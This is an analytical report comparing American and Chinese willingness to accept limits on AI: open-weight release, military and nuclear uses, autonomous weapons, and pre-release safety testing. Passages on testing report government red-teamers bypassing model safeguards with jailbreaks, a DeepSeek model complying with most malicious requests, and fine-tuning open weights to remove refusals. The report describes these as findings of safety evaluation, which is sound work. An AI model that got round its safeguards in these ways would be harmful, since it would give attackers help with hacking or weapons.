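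| No publication above a high level of ability | They keep selling access as they do now | They must serve customers from scarce chips |

A matched ban at the frontier seems likely to cost the United States little overall and might even bring in money. American companies that now run Chinese models would eventually have to pay more or use older ones. But the models they had already downloaded would keep working, and many of the customers who gave up waiting for new Chinese weights would probably buy access from American developers.

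Official support for open models, which seems to contradict this, depends partly on China. Bessent wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and would need them less if the best Chinese models were closed too. The Action Plan's other reasons, such as helping startups and protecting sensitive data, would still apply under a ban, but less capable open models could serve most of those purposes. The bigger obstacle is that the administration generally dislikes binding rules on American companies and thinks developers should decide what to publish. No American official has offered China a matched limit on open release, so the case that the United States would accept one rests only on American interests.

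China's interests could also change. Publishing suits companies that are behind and need users, but a company with one of the world's best models can charge for access. Alibaba already keeps some of its largest models closed. Beijing may also come to see open models as more dangerous. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, because the state already watches the internet closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He finds it more plausible that hacking tools built on open models will threaten Chinese interests and lead Beijing to favour control. The October draft's attention to malicious code is consistent with his view.

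### The more reluctant state in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, China is probably less willing than the United States (with perhaps 60% confidence) to accept a matched ban or a long delay on publishing the weights of frontier models. China would give up its developers' main route to foreign users, while the United States would give up little that its leading companies want. Xi also endorsed openness as recently as July. The main reason for doubt is that Washington has rejected binding rules far more loudly than Beijing has, and has never said it would make an exception for open weights.

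The United States is more reluctant than China to adopt a rule that would only require developers to register releases. China already has such a rule for some technologies, and the American government has shown no interest in one. Neither a ban nor a registration rule currently has both governments' support.

The final version of the export catalogue could overturn the first judgement. If it drops the automatic licences for open releases, or if officials use it to stop a leading developer from publishing, China will have accepted on its own much of what a matched ban would require. The judgement would also reverse if the United States refused a genuine Chinese offer, or if leading American companies published their best models with the government's encouragement. The strongest confirmation would be China refusing an American offer.

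## Limits on military AI

Neither government has offered the other a limit on training compute or open release. Biden and Xi did agree to a limit on military AI in 2024, in a single sentence about nuclear weapons. Trump's Treasury Secretary described a broader understanding with Xi in November 2026, but Beijing has not confirmed it.

A state may be willing to limit one military use of AI but not another. One possible use is in nuclear command, the people and systems that detect an attack, advise the leader and carry the order to launch. Another is in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Armed forces also use AI in many other decisions, such as drawing up target lists and planning cyberattacks.

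### Nuclear command

After Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way, a commitment too vague to rule anything out.

The United States had already made a similar promise on its own in 2022, when the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made comparable pledges that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. Six months later China made one, at least about the decision to use nuclear weapons. This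 is the closest the two governments have come to a matched restraint on AI, although the American promise didn't depend on China's answer.

The Lima sentence covers only a small part of nuclear command. Satellites and radars watch for missiles, and computers judge whether the signals mean an attack. Officers brief the leader and present the options. If the leader decides to launch, a communications network carries the order to the crews. AI could do much of the work at every stage except the decision without contradicting the Lima sentence. If a warning system wrongly reported an attack and the leader had ten minutes to respond, the leader would still make the decision, but the false report would largely determine it.

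The statement also has no legal force and no means of verification, and Biden left office nine weeks later. But Congress put a related principle into the annual defence law that December. The law made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The provision carries no penalty, but because it is a statute, it is the best evidence that the American position has outlasted the change of president.

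A UN General Assembly vote on December 1, 2025 seems to support the opposite conclusion. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted in favour, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The nine included the United States but not China.

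The American vote against the resolution is poor evidence that Washington wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. Britain and France also voted against it, three years after promising to keep humans in control. All three probably objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals, or to the resolution's link to eliminating nuclear weapons. China could have supported the resolution without giving up much, since nobody would check its compliance.

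### How Washington and Beijing define an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which Biden's Defense Department reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation.

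A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the forces receive them. Developers must test each weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must keep its attacks within the period and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Some systems are exempt from senior review, including supervised guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber tools or ban any category of weapon outright.

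In February 2023 the State Department proposed similar principles to other governments in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The endorsing states pledge to review the legality of their military AI, train the people who use it, test it thoroughly and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China has not. It isn't legally binding, and the Pentagon already followed most of the practices in it. The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped this from the November revision.

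China has set out its position in papers for the UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In 2018 it listed five characteristics of the weapons it thought the talks should cover, and said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. In 2022 it used the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit. It described other autonomous weapons as acceptable if they always remained under human control, could be suspended by people at any time, and complied with the laws of war.

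### China's five criteria

The first criterion is lethality, meaning the weapon carries a large enough charge, or some other means, to kill. Most armed systems meet it, so it excludes little apart from unarmed drones and jammers.

The second is autonomy, which China defines as the absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of carrying out a task. This is much narrower than the Pentagon's definition, which depends on whether the weapon needs a human once it is active. If an operator supervises any part of an attack, or can redirect the weapon on its way, the weapon falls outside the Chinese category but might still be autonomous by the Pentagon's standard.

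The third criterion is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Commanders have good reason to want to be able to call off an attack, because targets move and orders change. But some weapons can't be called off, especially those that fly without a radio link because an enemy might jam it.

The fourth is indiscriminate effect, meaning that the weapon must kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a new ban on weapons capable only of such attacks would add little.

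Finally, the weapon must evolve, meaning that it learns from its surroundings while operating and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations. Developers usually train the software in advance and leave it unchanged during a mission, partly because nobody can properly test a weapon that keeps changing.

The table applies the criteria to three existing weapons. Phalanx is an American gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles an area and dives into enemy radars. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. A UN panel of experts said in 2021 that it had been used in Libya and could attack without a data link to its operator.

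| Criterion | Phalanx | Harpy | Kargu-2, as the UN panel described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | No, the crew supervises it | Arguably, after launch | Arguably, after launch |
| Impossible to stop | No | Probably, after launch | Possibly, without a link |
| Kills regardless of target | No, it tracks incoming objects | No, it seeks radar signals | No, it seeks programmed targets |
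| Learns and exceeds expectations | No | No | No |

None of the three meets all five criteria, and it is hard to name any weapon in service that does. China's papers list the characteristics together and call the list non-exhaustive, so the natural reading is that a weapon needs all of them and perhaps others. A manufacturer could then exempt a weapon from the ban by adding an off switch or by stopping the software from learning in the field. China could support this ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

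China's description of acceptable weapons would restrict more than its five criteria for "unacceptable" ones. It requires that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, so a drone like Harpy would fail the requirement as soon as it lost contact, although it isn't "unacceptable" under the five criteria either. Applied as a rule, this requirement would in one respect be stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which allows a weapon to continue alone within the limits its commander set. If both countries agreed to it, it could have a real effect. But Chinese diplomats wrote these papers for negotiations, and the Chinese armed forces have published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

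The Pentagon uses a broad definition of autonomous weapons to decide which weapons need a review, while China uses a narrow one to decide which to ban. Both governments would allow a drone with an abort button to search an area for tanks and attack them on its own. The Pentagon would first require a senior review, and China would presumably call the weapon acceptable.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

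The General Assembly votes on disarmament texts twice, first in its First Committee and then in full session. The totals below show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | In favour | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | In favour | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |

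Computer Weekly, drawing on a UN meeting report, lists China among the eight states that abstained in the committee in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists it among the 15 that abstained in the full Assembly in 2024. In 2025, according to the United Nations, six states voted against, including the United States, and seven abstained, including China. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, almost certainly in error, since China abstained and Russia voted against.

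The American position changed after Trump returned to office, and a tougher text doesn't seem to be the reason. In 2024 the Assembly ordered talks in New York open to all states. The 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges", and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it a modest approach that failed to reflect most states' wish for urgent negotiations. The resolution did ask the states in the Geneva talks to complete the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and the Trump administration may have objected to that. Stop Killer Robots counts 163 states in favour of a further resolution in the First Committee in 2026.

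On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. It arranged informal, non-binding talks in Geneva where states could discuss the risks, the opportunities and proposals for new norms. The United States voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

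The Biden administration voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons but didn't want a treaty either. In 2023 the United States and several allies submitted draft articles to the Geneva talks that would mainly have prohibited weapons that could not be used lawfully. Like China's five criteria, the articles would have banned few weapons that armed forces wanted to keep.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. At its review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that the seven wanted to negotiate the treaty within a year and that more than 100 states supported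 a new law. After an all-night session, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia. The article doesn't describe China as an obstacle, but that is weak evidence that China wanted a treaty. Under a consensus rule, a state that privately dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another state blocks it, and China, with its long experience of these talks, would have known that Russia was likely to object.

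The conference is a good example of the law of the least ambitious program, though neither Washington nor Beijing was necessarily the least ambitious party. A bilateral bargain wouldn't need Russia's consent, but both governments would have to decide whether to limit weapons that Russia kept building.

### The military AI summits

Since 2023 a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has produced non-binding texts on the subject.

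| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Call to Action asked for little beyond responsible use and further discussion. The Seoul blueprint was more specific, saying that humans should keep control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but two months later Xi agreed in Lima to human control over the decision itself. China may have objected to the blueprint's wider wording, since "informing" a decision could include early warning. Or it may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, or disliked something else in the blueprint.

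About 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit in Spain endorsed its text, but the United States and China did not. Reuters reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, saw governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not. The American and Chinese decisions fit that description, but they would also fit a deadlock, in which each country prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint.

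At the summits and in the Assembly, Biden's government endorsed every text in the tables that came up while he was in office, and Trump's has endorsed none. China's record is steadier in the Assembly than at the summits, where it supported the mildest text but none after it. By this measure, China was more reluctant than the United States during 2024 but less reluctant by the end of 2025.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

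Two months before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, The Straits Times listed the question of which military decisions machines should never make as still open. The two presidents met on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on the question, and he called the understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

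Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the understanding between Trump and Xi in different ways. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

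These descriptions would permit very different things. If a commander sent 500 drones into an area and let them choose their own targets for two days, the operation would meet Bessent's last description, because a human launched it. It would violate the first, because no human would take part in the individual decisions to attack. Whether it would meet the second depends on whether each strike is a "major military action" or only the operation as a whole is.

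Bessent did not define "major". It could refer to the number of weapons, the number of people who might die, the importance of the target or the risk of starting a war. A single missile fired at a warship could be minor by the number of weapons but major by the risk of war. He also did not say whether the term includes cyberattacks, which can do great damage without an explosion, or defensive systems that must respond within seconds.

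It is just as unclear what human involvement would require. A person could choose each target, watch the system and be ready to stop it, or approve the operation at the start. The term "super intelligence" is also ambiguous. If it means all AI, the understanding applies to the software in an ordinary drone, but if the two governments take the term literally, few or no existing weapons are covered.

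China's official account does not confirm what Bessent described. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions, weapons or operations.

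Xi's words were hardly new either. At the White House on September 24, he had said that AI "must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed at that meeting to set up a channel for AI safety. The Chinese government did not mention any new limit on military AI in its account of the Shenzhen meeting.

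Xi may well have agreed in private to something close to Bessent's version. Human control of military AI is consistent with China's papers since 2021, and the Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent. But after the Lima meeting both governments published the same sentence, while after Shenzhen only the American side described a military commitment. That description came from Bessent, who as Treasury Secretary has no authority over the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

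Bessent also said that competition would not affect the understanding, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He evidently thinks the two countries can agree to a limit on launching attacks and still race to build better military AI. That makes the understanding easier for both sides to accept, but it would restrain little of what they are building.

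### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Contracts provide some evidence of how much freedom armed forces want. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include this term in AI contracts generally.

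Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote in February that they might prove critical to national defence, but current models were not reliable enough to run them without human involvement. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in developing weapons that operated without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore largely over who should set the limit. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military operations.

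When Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. A federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

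The US government's refusal is informative because the government was willing to give up one of its most capable suppliers and fight in court. If it really had no plans for weapons without human involvement, Anthropic's condition would have restricted it little in practice. Its refusal suggests that it wanted to keep the option open or cared a great deal about not letting a company decide. The second explanation is plausible, and a government that rejects limits from a supplier could still accept the same limits in an agreement with a rival.

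OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, reached as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, helps distinguish between the two explanations. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon agreed not to let the company's models independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. So the Pentagon would accept a written limit if it matched the government's existing rules. But the Pentagon writes its own policy and can change it. A promise to China would be harder to change, and nothing in the dispute suggests that the Pentagon would welcome one.

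The surveillance condition is less relevant to matching a rival, since it was about Americans, not the rival's forces. It mainly supports the view that the administration objects to outside limits in general.

### Chinese contracts and the thinner record

China has no case of equal importance. No leading Chinese AI company has publicly refused to let the armed forces use its models for a particular purpose, and one that did could expect serious trouble with the Party. A similar dispute could happen in private and leave no court record.

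Researchers can still learn something from published tenders and contract awards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from the Chinese armed forces in 2023 and 2024. The suppliers included many private companies and universities as well as large state-owned arms makers. The notices show broad demand for military AI but generally don't specify how much control an operator will keep over a finished weapon.

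A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek's models, and an earlier tender for robot dogs that could scout in packs. Reuters also described an autonomous military vehicle that the state-owned company Norinco had advertised as running on DeepSeek. It could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed. Tenders are weaker evidence than deployed weapons because they show what an army wants, and they leave out secret programmes.

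The United States was buying similar technology, and both armed forces clearly want more autonomous systems. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, partly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

The United States is more open than China, which biases the comparison, mostly in China's favour. American reluctance appears in court filings, contracts and interviews, while evidence about China consists largely of diplomatic papers and votes, which a government can produce without giving up much. A simple count of hostile acts would therefore show many more on the American side. Secrecy also hides any strict internal rules the Chinese armed forces may have, so the bias could partly run against China. It seems reasonable to give China's supportive statements less weight than their number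 suggests, and to treat small differences between the two governments as no difference.

### Verdicts by type of limit

Neither the United States nor China is currently holding the other back from promising that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise provides some minimum restraint, although nobody can verify it. China is perhaps slightly more reluctant (about 55% confidence) to accept a bilateral rule that also covers early warning and communications. The United States adopted wider human control for itself in 2022, and China has published nothing equivalent. The United States is more reluctant to accept such a rule from the UN General Assembly.

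The United States is probably less willing than China to accept a binding treaty of any kind on autonomous weapons (about 65% confidence). The Trump administration votes against even mild resolutions, while China says it would support a ban. But China's proposed ban would cover almost no real weapons. If a treaty limited weapons that both armed forces want, the evidence doesn't show which country would be more reluctant, and the limits both would accept probably go little further than the existing laws of war.

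There is also no good basis for calling either state more reluctant on other military decisions. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding correctly, the minimum shared rule could be that a human must approve the launch of a major operation. A Chinese statement repeating the commitment, or a joint text defining "major", would be much better evidence than his interview. If Beijing denied having agreed to it, China would become the more reluctant state on these decisions.

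## Safety testing before release

A government would sacrifice much less by testing models before release than by capping their training or giving up a weapon, and both countries already do some testing. China makes companies test their public AI services and can keep a service off the market, but its compulsory tests mainly concern what a model may say. American testers check whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the federal government only asks companies to take part.

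A comparison of the two systems has to cover whether testing is compulsory, what it looks for, who carries it out and whether the state can stop a release. A system can be strict on one of these points and lax on another. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but wrote working malware could pass a compulsory test of political content and fail a voluntary test of hacking ability.

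### Federal testing in the United States

Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require companies to share safety test results. These tests checked whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order compelled disclosure more than testing, because until the government issued guidance on how to test, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. It also gave officials no power to stop a release.

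In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for skill in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers also tried known methods of getting past the model's safeguards, and most of them worked, as they had on other companies' models. Anthropic decided when to release the model, and had already done so when the institutes published these results that November.

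The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The agreements with companies stayed voluntary.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The assessment covers national security risks, according to Williams (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order*. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government can't approve or block a launch.

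The White House finalised the testing framework by early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a way to test advanced American models for hacking ability, and notes that it came weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check which tests it contained or what result would worry the testers.

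Cameron calls the order a drastic shift, and it is a change for an administration that began by revoking Biden's order. It goes further than Biden's in one respect, because officials would examine the model itself as well as read the company's results. But companies can refuse this examination, and the voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of AI companies signed in late September did not change that, though it added independent audits. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that nobody should have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

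### State laws and the attempts to override them

The compulsory American rules come from individual states. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed a weaker law, which took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new frontier model.

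The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from certain causes, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

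This is a weak form of compulsory testing for catastrophic risk. Each company chooses its own tests, so a company that promised little could easily keep its word. California does not run the tests and can't stop a release because of a bad result. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027.

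Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December lawmakers left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. Trump then ordered court challenges to some of the state laws, since a president can't repeal them.

California's law is poor evidence of what the United States would accept in a bargain with China, because the federal government does the negotiating and has tried to get rid of rules of this kind. The law does show that the leading American companies can work under a compulsory rule on catastrophic risk, since most of them are based in California.

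### How a Chinese service gets approval

In practice, most general-purpose chatbots need the security assessment required by China's generative AI measures of 2023. The Cyberspace Administration has built a filing procedure around this requirement:

1. The company checks its training data and tests the model, or hires an outside firm to do so.
2. It sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration its assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
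3. Provincial officials review the documents and try the model themselves. They can send the company back to make changes.
4. The national office reviews the case and can consult other ministries.
5. If the national office is satisfied, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

A company that builds its service on someone else's approved model needs only a simpler local registration. Many services must also file details of their algorithms under earlier rules from 2022.

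The filing procedure works in practice like a licence rather than a notification, because a company can't lawfully open the service to the Chinese public without completing it. Baidu, for example, presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, after regulators had cleared a first group of services. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure.

The procedure has large gaps, however. It covers only public services in mainland China, which leaves out any model that a company sells only abroad. Publishing weights for download also doesn't clearly count as offering a service. Regulators could therefore hold back a chatbot in China while people around the world were already running the same model.

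### What the Chinese assessment looks for

TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in early 2024, lists the 31 risks, in five categories, that companies have to test for. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps the same list of risks.

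| Category | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
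| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The company can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering all 17 risks in the first two categories, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. A further set of harmless questions, about subjects such as China's political system and history, tests whether the model refuses too much. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample.

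Political content makes up less of this list than the system's reputation suggests. Three risks in the first category are clearly political: subverting state power, harming the country's security or image, and promoting separatism. They account for about 10% of the list and 13% of the minimum questions. The whole category, which also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, accounts for 26% and 35%.

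These shares probably understate how much politics matters, because officials might tolerate a few poor answers about trade secrets but not about Xi. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies, often about political sensitivities and Xi himself. The standard gives minimum numbers, but it doesn't show which failures would lead officials to reject a model.

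None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattack, biological misuse or loss of control. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for models that could help write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test questions or pass mark for these dangers. A company testing for terrorism or illegal content could include a question about growing a virus, but it isn't required to.

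Refusal testing would also be inadequate for these dangers even if the list included them. A refusal test measures whether the finished service declines a request, while a test of dangerous capabilities measures what the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards. A 95% refusal rate offers little protection once the weights are public, because users can train the model to stop refusing.

### Chinese guidance on graver dangers

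Chinese officials take these dangers seriously in their guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 warns that models could spread knowledge useful for making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI could escape human control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Associated Press in September 2026 that Chinese governance documents identify finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as potentially exposed to risks from frontier AI. But neither the framework nor a list of exposed sectors obliges developers to do any testing.

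Some companies have promised more. In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made a separate set of promises through an industry alliance. These included red-teaming models before release, which means having testers attack them to find weaknesses. Both sets of promises are voluntary and are better evidence about the companies than about Beijing.

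China also has people who can run these tests. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published evaluations in July 2025 that covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Earlier that year, at a side event of the Paris summit, leading research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a national network that serves as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But it is made up of existing bodies, and no published rule gives it access to unreleased models. The United States and nine partners launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 that did not include China.

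As of December 2026, China still appears to have no published rule that requires testing for cyberattack, biological misuse or loss of control. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no specific tests. Draft rules from December 2025 on humanlike companion services would require further assessments, mainly because of harms such as emotional dependence. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 addresses malicious code, but it only controls exports and doesn't require developers to assess what their models can do.

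### Is China stricter?

China can keep a chatbot off the market and the United States cannot, so many people describe China as the stricter regulator. But China is not stricter about the dangers that most concern safety researchers.

| System | Compulsory? | What it looks for | Who tests | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023–2025 | Reporting was | Biological weapons, hacking, self-replication | The company | No |
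| US federal framework, 2026 | No | Mainly hacking | The government | No |
| California's law, in force since 2026 | Yes, under the company's own plan | Catastrophic risks | The company | No |
| Chinese filing, since 2023 | Yes, for public services | Banned content, discrimination, rights, accuracy | The company, then officials | Yes, within mainland China |
| Chinese framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Includes weapons and loss of control | Left to developers | No |

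Tests on Chinese models suggest that the filing procedure does little to prevent serious misuse. In September 2025 CAISI put overtly malicious requests to several models, using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is an American agency judging a rival's product, and it tested downloaded models without the extra filters that a Chinese service would have. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by bias or missing filters alone.

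American testing has a political side too. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. His AI Action Plan called for CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. But no American rule makes political content a condition of releasing a model to the public, and a company that doesn't want federal customers can ignore the procurement order.

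Almost all of the US government's pre-release testing concerns catastrophic or national security risks, while China's compulsory assessment does not directly cover any of them. The American tests have also become narrower. Biden's order covered self-replication, an aspect of loss of control, whereas the 2026 framework seems to concentrate on hacking.

### The planned exchange of testing practices

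In 2026 the two governments began to discuss testing with each other. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. It was the first of Trump's second term, but Biden's officials had already met a Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024, without any joint result.

After Trump and Xi met at the White House that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Both describe a dialogue about "risks and benefits", and neither mentions testing. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

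On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The summit in Shenzhen the following week was supposed to advance the dialogue. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contained no commitment to slow development.

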